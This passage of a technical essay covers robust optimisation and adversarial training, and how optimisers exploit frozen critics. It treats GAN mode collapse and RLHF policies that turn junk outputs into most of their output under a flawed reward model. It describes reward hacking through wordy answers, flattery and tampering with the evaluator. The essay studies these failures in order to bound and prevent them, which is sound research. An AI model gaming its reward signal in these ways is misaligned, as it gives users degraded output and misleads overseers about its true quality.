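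Mądry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and infers that it falls in the opposite direction, which doesn't follow when several maximisers tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that stepping against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss. One remedy is to compute many maximisers and look for a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, remarks that the missing descent does not seem to matter in practice.

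The search may not find a maximiser at all, which probably matters more. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes an inner problem where the adversary maximises $\max(x', 0)^2$ over $x'$ between $-1$ and 1. The maximum is at $x' = 1$, but the function is flat for $x' \le 0$, and a search that gets stuck there can return a gradient of zero. Training then stops, although the worst-case loss is still high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training because the search may miss the maximiser, but that such training works well in practice against the kind of attack it used.

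Mądry and colleagues offer a partial defence. If the search finds only a local maximum, that point is still the true maximum over some smaller set $\mathcal{S}'$, and the theorem then holds for an adversary confined to $\mathcal{S}'$. This explains why training makes progress, but it is a weak guarantee because nobody knows what $\mathcal{S}'$ contains, and it may change at the next step.

### A bound from above

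A single adversary gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and duality supplies the upper bound. For the density-ratio cap of 5, pick any number $\eta$ and write $(\ell-\eta)_+$ for the amount by which the loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. Then, for every distribution $q$ that respects the cap,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_q[(\ell-\eta)_+] \;\le\; \eta + 5\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

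The first inequality holds because every loss is at most $\eta$ plus its excess over $\eta$. The second holds because $q$ makes no case more than five times as common as it is in the reference data. Since $q$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, we can compute the bound from the reference data alone, and it holds for every allowed distribution.

For the model with loss 1 on 10% of cases, the upper bound at $\eta = 0$ is $0 + 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. At $\eta = 0.5$ it is $0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which is looser but still valid. An adversary that doubles the share of bad cases gives a lower bound of 0.2, and one that multiplies it by five gives 0.5. The best upper and lower bounds are both 0.5, so the worst-case risk is exactly 0.5.

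If we stop searching for the worst distribution too early, the model therefore looks safer than it is, and we lose the guarantee. Stopping the search for the best $\eta$ too early leaves the guarantee intact, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

Other uncertainty sets have similar duals. For a KL budget $r$, any positive $\lambda$ gives the upper bound $\lambda r + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. With the earlier budget of 0.51, $\lambda = 1$ gives a bound of 0.67 and $\lambda = 0.455$ gives 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues explain that duality generally turns a search over infinitely many variables (the probabilities) into a search over a few numbers that must satisfy infinitely many constraints. Someone still has to check these constraints, typically one for every possible data point. This is easy for the reweighting sets used here, because only the examples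 in the reference sample matter.

When there are too many constraints to check, cutting-plane algorithms build up a list of cases. They solve the problem for the cases on the list, find the case whose constraint the solution violates most, add it, and solve again. Old cases stay on the list, which prevents the endless cycle of the previous section. If any mix of the groups is allowed and the list holds only group A, the solution is $x = 0$. The search then adds group B, and the next solution is $x = 0.5$, where no mix is worse than the two cases on the list. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of variables, though Kuhn and colleagues report that a few rounds often suffice in practice.

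A method that needs less computation draws a sample of cases once and solves for that sample. It works only for convex problems, and its guarantee is only statistical. With a single number to choose, 90 sampled cases are enough for 99% confidence that the solution fails on at most 5% of new cases drawn in the same way, but those 5% could include the worst case.

### A certificate for neural networks

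For a Wasserstein set, the constraint ranges over all possible inputs, including ones nobody has collected. Sinha and colleagues found a way to handle it when the adversary's budget is small. They start from the dual

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\},$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \sup_{z}\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

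Here $c(z,z_0)$ is the transport cost of moving a data point from $z_0$ to $z$, $\rho$ is the largest average transport cost the adversary may incur, and $\gamma \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The surrogate loss $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the highest value, over all $z$, of the loss at $z$ minus the penalty $\gamma c(z,z_0)$. For any $\gamma \ge 0$, $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$ is a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

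But the certificate is valid only if we find the true maximum in $\phi_\gamma$, and for a general network the search might stop at a lower peak. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by assuming the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most $L$ when the input moves by one unit. The movement cost curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, so when $\gamma > L$, the loss minus $\gamma$ times that cost is strongly concave. It has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

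A one-dimensional example can be solved exactly. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 z^2$, so that $L = 1$, and let the cost be $\tfrac12(z-z_0)^2$. The data consist of one point at $z_0 = 1$, where the loss is 0.5. With $\gamma = 2$, the adversary moves the point to $z = 2$, and the surrogate loss is $2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the certificate is $2\rho + 1$.

| Budget $\rho$ | True worst-case risk | Certificate with $\gamma = 2$ |
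|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

The certificate is exact at $\rho = 0.5$, the transport cost of moving from 1 to 2, and slightly loose at other values of $\rho$. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty for moving, so the surrogate is infinite.

In training, Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in advance and accept whatever budget it corresponds to. For each sampled data point, the algorithm runs a few steps of gradient ascent (15 in their experiments) to find the worst $z$, then updates $\theta$ at that $z$. This takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

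Their Theorem 2 covers the realistic case in which each inner search ends within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Let $F$ be the average surrogate loss. After $T$ steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ collects constants such as the noise in the gradients, and $L_{\theta z}$ measures how fast the gradient in $\theta$ changes when the input moves. A small left-hand side means that training has come close to a point where the robust objective is flat, though perhaps not to its lowest point. Four times as many steps halve the first term on the right. The second term stays the same however long training lasts, and only a better inner search reduces it.

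A frozen adversary has no such $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires the search to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum at every $\theta^t$ that training visits. If the search runs only once, the shortfall is the inner gap, which depends on where training takes $\theta$. In the frozen run above, the first search was exact, but the gap then rose from 0 to 0.5. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the largest possible gap could make the bound too loose to use, as it did for the 90/10 mix.

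The training set is only a sample of the population, so Theorem 3 adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of examples $n$. With high probability, the bound holds for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ simultaneously, so it remains valid for a model trained on the same sample. Sinha and colleagues admit that the margin may be too large for security-critical uses, since it grows with the complexity of the network, and they leave the margin out when they plot their certificates. They also give a version for a separate test set that needs no margin, but it covers only distributions close to the test sample itself.

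On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the surrogate problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved $\gamma$ to defend against larger changes, it was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of them. For those images, the search may miss the maximum, and the computed certificate may be too low. They acknowledge that with large budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

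The method can still be a useful heuristic where its guarantee doesn't apply. In one experiment, an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary disturbed the cart's state, and was then tested with altered physics. With a heavier pole, this robust agent kept the pole up for 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an ordinary agent. With stronger gravity, the figures were 399 and 190.

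### Hard problems and loose bounds

The smoothness condition excludes networks with ReLU units, the most common kind. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the slope of the loss changes abruptly. Sinha and colleagues, building on work by Katz and others, prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. A method that solved every instance quickly could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The problem may still be easy for a particular network. Sinha and colleagues recommend using smooth units instead. The inner problem remains the bottleneck in current work. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which builds uncertainty sets from several families of distributions, calls the inner worst-case expectation the central challenge.

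*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) shows how far off a lower bound can be. The paper tests an image classifier with 84.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a fixed Wasserstein set around the test images. An existing attack, which replaces each image with one altered version, reduced accuracy to 46.71%. Le and colleagues instead collected several candidate versions of each image and solved a linear program to decide how much probability to move to each. This lets the adversary concentrate the total change the set allows on the images that are easiest to change. Accuracy fell to 31.42% with candidates from the existing attack and to 25.19% with candidates from their own search.

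All three tests used the same classifier and uncertainty set. The estimate of worst-case error from the first attack was at least 21 percentage points too low. The gap may be larger, because the new attack also gives only a lower bound on the error.

Le and colleagues also found a problem that better computation can't fix. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a smooth stand-in for the error rate. With ten classes, a correct but very unsure answer can have a loss of almost $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, while a wrong answer can have a loss as low as $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. They prove that the worst-case cross-entropy can therefore be lower for a model that the adversary fools almost always than for one it never fools. Dividing a certified bound on cross-entropy by $\log 2$ still gives a bound on the error rate, since every error has a loss of at least $\log 2$. But the model with the lower certified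 cross-entropy may make more errors.

The usual Lipschitz certificate bounds the worst-case risk by taking the risk on the original data and adding the adversary's budget times the steepest slope the loss has anywhere. This bound is often much too high. A gradient certificate uses the slope at the data points instead, but *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) points out that this is not a true upper bound, because it holds only in the limit of tiny budgets. For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 z^2$ and the adversary may move a single data point at 1 by a distance of 1. The worst-case risk is then 2. The slope of this loss is unbounded, so there is no Lipschitz certificate, and the gradient certificate gives $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, which is too low.

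Chu's alternative is to find the most the loss can rise when a data point moves by each distance, and then take the lowest concave curve that lies on or above these increases. In this example it gives exactly 2. For a deep network these increases are usually too hard to compute, so Chu bounds them layer by layer, which often gives a tighter result than a Lipschitz bound. For example, if every input to a layer of sigmoid units can change by up to 8, the Lipschitz bound on the change in each output is 2, while Chu's is 0.96. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so none can change by more than 1.

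### When the reference is wrong

Even an exact certificate depends on the reference sample. Suppose 10% of real cases have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, but we collect only 20 examples. There is a 12% chance that all 20 have loss 0. The worst-case risk is then also 0 under any cap on the density ratio, because the adversary can only reweight cases in the sample. For a similar reason, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) states that KL sets typically fail to contain the unknown true distribution with a stated confidence. Wasserstein sets can do so if their radius is large enough.

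However, the necessary radius may be very large. Cevher notes that in the worst case, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size $n$ and the population shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as much data, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions. A set wide enough to contain the population for certain could easily require budgets at which the surrogate problem is no longer concave. The margin in Theorem 3 avoids this problem by bounding the sampling error directly, but it assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the reference distribution $P_0$. If all the data come from one hospital, adding more patients from that hospital will shrink the margin without bringing the uncertainty set any closer to patients elsewhere.

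## How an optimiser exploits a frozen critic

The adversaries in the previous section change the data a model receives, whereas a critic scores the model's outputs. If the critic overrates certain outputs and never changes, the outer player can improve its score by producing more of them. We begin with generative adversarial networks (GANs) because we can write down exactly what the inner maximisation contributes there.

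### When the value of the game measures a distance

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, call the critic a discriminator. It takes an image $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. The generator $G$ and the discriminator play

$$\min_G \max_D V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

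To find the best discriminator for a given generator, we can treat each image separately. An image with probability $a$ among real images and $b$ among generated ones contributes $a \log D + b \log(1-D)$ to the value, which is largest at $D = a/(a+b)$. Call this optimal discriminator $D^*_G$. Substituting it into the value gives

$$V(G, D^*_G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{real}} \,\|\, p_G).$$

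The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical and has a maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no images in common. A generator facing the optimal discriminator can therefore reach the lowest possible value, $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, only by reproducing the real distribution.

Any discriminator other than the optimal one gives a lower value, so it provides only a lower bound on the divergence. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state such a bound for a family of divergences. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) adds that the bound is tight only if the discriminator is optimal.

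Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, and ignore all other differences between images. At first, 90% of the generator's images show cats. The best discriminator then gives each cat a 36% chance of being real and each dog an 83% chance. We then freeze the discriminator and train the generator.

| Generator's output | Value, frozen discriminator | Value, best discriminator | JSD |
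|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | −1.18 | −1.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | −1.72 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Only dogs | −2.40 | −0.95 | 0.22 |

The generator's best response is to produce only dogs. It passes through the perfect mix on the way, but the value under the frozen discriminator keeps falling, and by the end the divergence has doubled. No generator can get a value below −1.39 against the best discriminator, so any lower value, such as the final −2.40 here, proves that the discriminator isn't optimal. A value above −1.39 is possible whether or not the discriminator is optimal.

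### Collapse onto a single output

A frozen discriminator will rate one image, say a particular picture of a dog, above all the others. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the optimal generator against any fixed discriminator produces that one image every time. The generator's part of the loss is an average over its outputs, so it is lowest when every output is the image the discriminator rates highest.

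Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator can lead to "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns many different noise inputs into the same image. Their proof that training recovers the real distribution assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the generator changes only slightly in between. In their experiments, they alternated single steps of each and relied on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its optimum. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), convergence also requires updating the generator and discriminator directly as functions, but in practice training updates their network weights.

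Even ordinary GAN training holds the discriminator fixed during each generator step, so Metz and colleagues describe each of these steps as a partial collapse toward the images the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then lowers its scores for those images, and the generator moves on to others. When Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle, the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

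Their remedy, called unrolling, simulates $K$ further updates of the discriminator before each generator step. Write $q_K(\theta)$ for the discriminator after those updates. The generator then follows the gradient

$$\frac{d f(\theta, q_K(\theta))}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial q_K}\,\frac{d q_K}{d\theta}.$$

The first term treats the discriminator as fixed. The second accounts for how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. It discourages the generator from concentrating on one output, because the discriminator would soon give that output a lower score. The second term vanishes at the inner maximum, as Danskin's theorem in the previous section implies, so it matters only when the inner search is incomplete, as it nearly always is for neural networks.

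With ten unrolled steps, the generator covered all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues also built a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 31 of the 1,000 kinds with ordinary training and 327 with unrolling. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the figures were 628 and 817, so doubling the discriminator's size helped more than unrolling did.

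### Why the final discriminator can't be reused

It may seem that the discriminator to freeze is the one from the end of a successful run. But at equilibrium the generated images are indistinguishable from the real ones, and the optimal discriminator returns one half for all of them. If it returns one half everywhere, then

$$V(G, \tfrac12) = \log\tfrac12 + \log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$$

for every generator, including one that outputs static. Every generator gets the perfect value and none gets a gradient. The chooser who tosses a coin in the cake example has the same defect.

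A real discriminator could be worse than useless. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the optimal discriminator needn't be defined on images found in neither the data nor the generator's output. At equilibrium, that means every image except real ones, so the network's output on static depends on accidents of training and may well be above one half. A new generator starts out producing something like static, so the old discriminator might reward it for continuing to do so.

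Learned reward functions have a related problem. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) found that rewards learned from preferences can fail to train new policies from scratch. The paper argues that the usual test may miss this failure because it looks only at the policy trained alongside the reward. A plausible explanation for the failure is that the reward had to be accurate only on that policy's behaviour at each stage of its training.

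Reusing a frozen reward function doesn't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty reward functions for simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, then froze the corrected versions and trained new policies on them. Performance was near-optimal in all three, but in the glucose simulation it deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair, which in effect limits how far the policy can go beyond the behaviour the repair covered.

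### What a small critic cannot detect

If training instead finds the best available discriminator at every step, the guarantee covers only differences that the available discriminators can detect. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) studies discriminators with $p$ parameters. It defines the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average score that any of these discriminators gives them.

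A generator that can only reproduce a memorised sample of real images can still score well. Arora and colleagues prove that its neural net distance from the real distribution is at most $\varepsilon$ once the sample contains about $p/\varepsilon^2$ images, where $p$ is the number of discriminator parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of substantially different discriminators of this size is limited, so a large enough sample makes the average score on the sample close to the average on the real distribution for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because it is limited by its capacity.

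With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 100 million images. That may still be too few to capture the variety in a distribution, because the number of distinct peaks can grow exponentially with the dimension. Stronger measures of distance detect the memorisation. Arora and colleagues compare a high-dimensional bell curve with a memorised sample of any size polynomial in the dimension. The JSD is $\log 2$, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1, in a distribution whose points typically lie about 1 from the centre.

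In the first section's terms, $Q$ is the set of discriminators with $p$ parameters, and the guarantee covers only those discriminators. A restricted $Q$ can still be enough if it suits the generators. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes later work with examples in which some generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and a small neural net distance then implies a small Wasserstein distance.

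### How optimisation selects for a reward model's errors

A reward model has no stream of real answers to compare with the policy's answers, so freezing it removes the only information it had about what to correct. Consider a single prompt and let $e(y) = r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overstates the true quality of output $y$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

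The average score therefore overstates the average true reward by the policy's expected critic error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference, with the sign reversed, the proxy gap, and treats wordy answers, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit it. The optimiser maximises only the average score, so it gains as much from a point of critic error as from a point of true reward.

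To see which of the two grows, we need the policy that training aims for. With the usual KL penalty, this is the exponential solution that the first section stated without a derivation. *EXACT* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0.$$

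The logarithm of the probability ratio is therefore $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the only maximum, because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave. If one output scores $\beta$ points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e \approx 2.7$ times what it was under the reference policy. If it scores $2\beta$ points higher, the ratio is 7.4 times what it was.

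We can treat $1/\beta$ as the pressure on the policy. Differentiating the formula shows that, as the pressure rises, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. For the error and the true reward, this gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[e]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*).$$

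If the critic's errors are unrelated to quality, the average score and the average true reward both rise with optimisation pressure, but the true reward rises by less. The average true reward falls only if the critic overrates bad outputs strongly enough for the negative covariance between its errors and quality to outweigh the variance in quality.

### A worked example

Suppose 99% of the reference policy's outputs have a score and a true quality of 0.5. The other 1% are junk, with a score of 1.2 and a true quality of 0. The average critic error under the reference policy is only $0.01 \times 1.2 = 0.012$. Optimising at pressure $1/\beta$ multiplies the odds of junk, initially 1 to 99, by $e^{0.7/\beta}$.

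| $\beta$ | Share of junk | Mean score | Mean true quality | Mean critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 | 2.7% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 9.4% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.14 | 0.04 | 1.10 |

At $\beta = 0.7$ the damage is slight, and someone watching the policy could easily conclude that the reward model was safe to optimise. At $\beta = 0.1$ almost all of the policy's output is junk. The optimiser is still working correctly, because this policy's reward is 0.75 after subtracting a KL penalty of 0.39 ($0.1 \times 3.9$), compared with 0.51 for the reference policy.

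Making junk a hundred times rarer protects against only about twice the optimisation pressure. If one output in 100 is junk before optimisation, junk becomes the majority when $\beta$ falls below about 0.15. If one in 10,000 is junk, the threshold is about 0.076.

*From Approximation to Emergence* states that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference policy can produce. This policy is analogous to the generator that produces a single image, with a reward model in place of the critic.

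Developers sometimes reset the reference policy to the current policy and continue training, which lets optimisation pressure accumulate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if every round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/k$. Seven rounds at the mild setting of $\beta = 0.7$ would turn 92% of the outputs into junk. In the paper's experiments, however, the resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a lower $\beta$ did, which this calculation can't explain. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds the same accumulation in the mathematics of image generators. A reference that follows the policy slowly delays the concentration, but it still tends to happen without a penalty tied to the original model.

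Exploitation doesn't require training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a fixed policy writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the example, the reward model picks a junk answer whenever one appears, which happens 63% of the time with 100 answers and 95% with 300. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) also warns that a larger $N$ may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

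### What exploitation requires

The example fails because four conditions hold together:

1. The critic gives some bad outputs a higher score than good ones.
2. The policy can reach those outputs from where it starts.
3. Training applies enough pressure to make them common.
4. Nothing corrects the critic along the way.

The first condition is easy to meet. Wang and colleagues argue that any single score compresses many aspects of quality, so very different outputs get the same score. In their example, a flawed evaluator can't tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the false-positive region is the set of bad outputs it accepts.

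Some errors are harmless, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse training by small gradient steps and find that an output generally gains probability only if its score is above the policy's current average. If the junk scored 0.3, the critic would still overrate it by 0.3, but training would make it rarer.

Some of the critic's errors even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. Training on the true reward stalls at the mediocre output for a long time, but training on a critic that wrongly gives that output −1 reaches the best one without stalling. The proofs assume a single prompt and a simplified policy, but the researchers also found stalling when they trained a language model with partial credit for answers that met one of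 two requirements.

The reference policy limits which of the critic's errors the optimiser can exploit. If an output has zero probability under the reference policy, the formula for $\pi_\beta$ also gives it zero probability. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to improbable outputs barely affect the policy for a limited training time $T$, but the initial probability that their theorem allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with $T$. Longer training can thus let errors on rarer outputs affect the policy, much as a lower $\beta$ does in the example.

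A small KL divergence doesn't always keep the policy away from large errors. Suppose one output in a million scores 1,000 and the policy learns to produce such outputs 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, yet the mean score rises by 10. If the scores followed a bell curve, a one-in-a-million score would be less than five standard deviations above the mean, and the same shift would raise the mean by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

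Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then some policy has an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error alone, that policy's true quality can be no better than the reference policy's. They also prove that lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

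Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, mostly by sampling tens of thousands of texts and plotting their scores. The scores looked light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings that one of the models scores too highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. These results suggest that extreme exploitation was unlikely for these models. They don't rule out the ordinary kind in the worked example, where the scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice.

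The last condition distinguishes a frozen critic from a GAN's discriminator, which gets at least one update before every generator step. At $\beta = 0.2$ a quarter of the outputs are junk, so people who labelled a few dozen would notice. A reward model trained on those labels could stop giving junk a score of 1.2. Wang and colleagues warn that a critic and a policy that adapt to each other may preserve their blind spots, so correcting them takes more than a routine update.

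### A limit on the damage

Suppose someone can prove that the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$, in either direction, on every output. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average score and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest average true reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - 2\varepsilon.$$

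The outer steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher average score than $\hat\pi$. Optimising the frozen critic therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward, however strong the optimiser is. The same argument works with a KL penalty if we subtract it from both rewards. This is the exception from the second section, where a fixed adversary is enough because the inner gap is provably small for every $\theta$.

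The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one output has a true quality of 0.8 and another 0.6, and the critic, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, gives both a score of 0.7. An optimiser may pick either, and if it picks the worse one, the true quality is lower by 0.2, which is $2\varepsilon$.

A uniform bound on the error also limits how far the trained policy can drift from the one that the true reward would have produced. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds the average ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an output. If every error is at most $\varepsilon$, the bound is $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 2.7. In the worked example the largest error is 1.2, which at the same $\beta$ gives a bound of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. The paper's lemma allows subtracting a constant from the error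 first, because an error that is the same for every output does no harm.

### Why held-out accuracy doesn't provide this bound

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it agrees with people about pairs of answers it didn't see in training. This measures average performance on answers from one distribution, whereas the bound concerns the worst output the policy could reach.

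In the worked example, only 2% of random pairs from the reference policy contain one junk output and one good one. If ordinary outputs differed slightly in quality and the critic ranked them all correctly, its accuracy would be 98%. Even if people inspected 1,000 outputs and found no junk, they could only be 95% confident that junk makes up less than about 0.3% of outputs. With a score lead of 0.7 and $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation could still raise that 0.3% to 77%.

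Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, while the exponential formula depends on it. A critic that scores junk 0.01 points above a good answer makes the same ranking error as one that scores it 0.7 points above, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the smaller lead multiplies the odds of junk by 1.1 and the larger one by about 1,100. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

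Accuracy is also a weak guide in experiments. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors when the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

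To turn an average error into a guarantee, one also has to know how much more common training can make each output. Let $C_\pi$ be the average of $(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2$ over outputs from the reference policy, a measure of how poorly the reference data cover $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} \;\sqrt{C_\pi}.$$

In the worked example, the first factor is 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second factor is 9.2, so the bound is 1.10, which matches the actual error to two decimal places. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures coverage in essentially this way, using the chi-squared divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy.

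Nobody knows in advance which policy the optimiser will produce, so for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a guarantee whose coefficient covers all policies. This coefficient can be very large for language models. If the optimised policy always produces an output that the reference policy produces once in a trillion attempts, $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ is a million, and a typical error of 0.001 on the reference policy's outputs still allows an error of 1,000 on that one.

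## Adversaries that are updated but search too weakly

Training against a frozen critic fails because nothing searches for the critic's errors after training begins. Adversarial training of image classifiers avoids this fault by computing new perturbations for the current network at every step. But a weak search may not find the worst perturbation, so the training loss can be low while the worst-case risk is high.

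Image classifiers are useful for studying this because researchers can partly measure the inner gap. They train a network against an attack that uses little compute, then run a more thorough one on the trained network. The extra loss that the thorough attack finds is a lower bound on the gap. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap itself the network's "obscurity" to the low-compute attack.

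### One step or many

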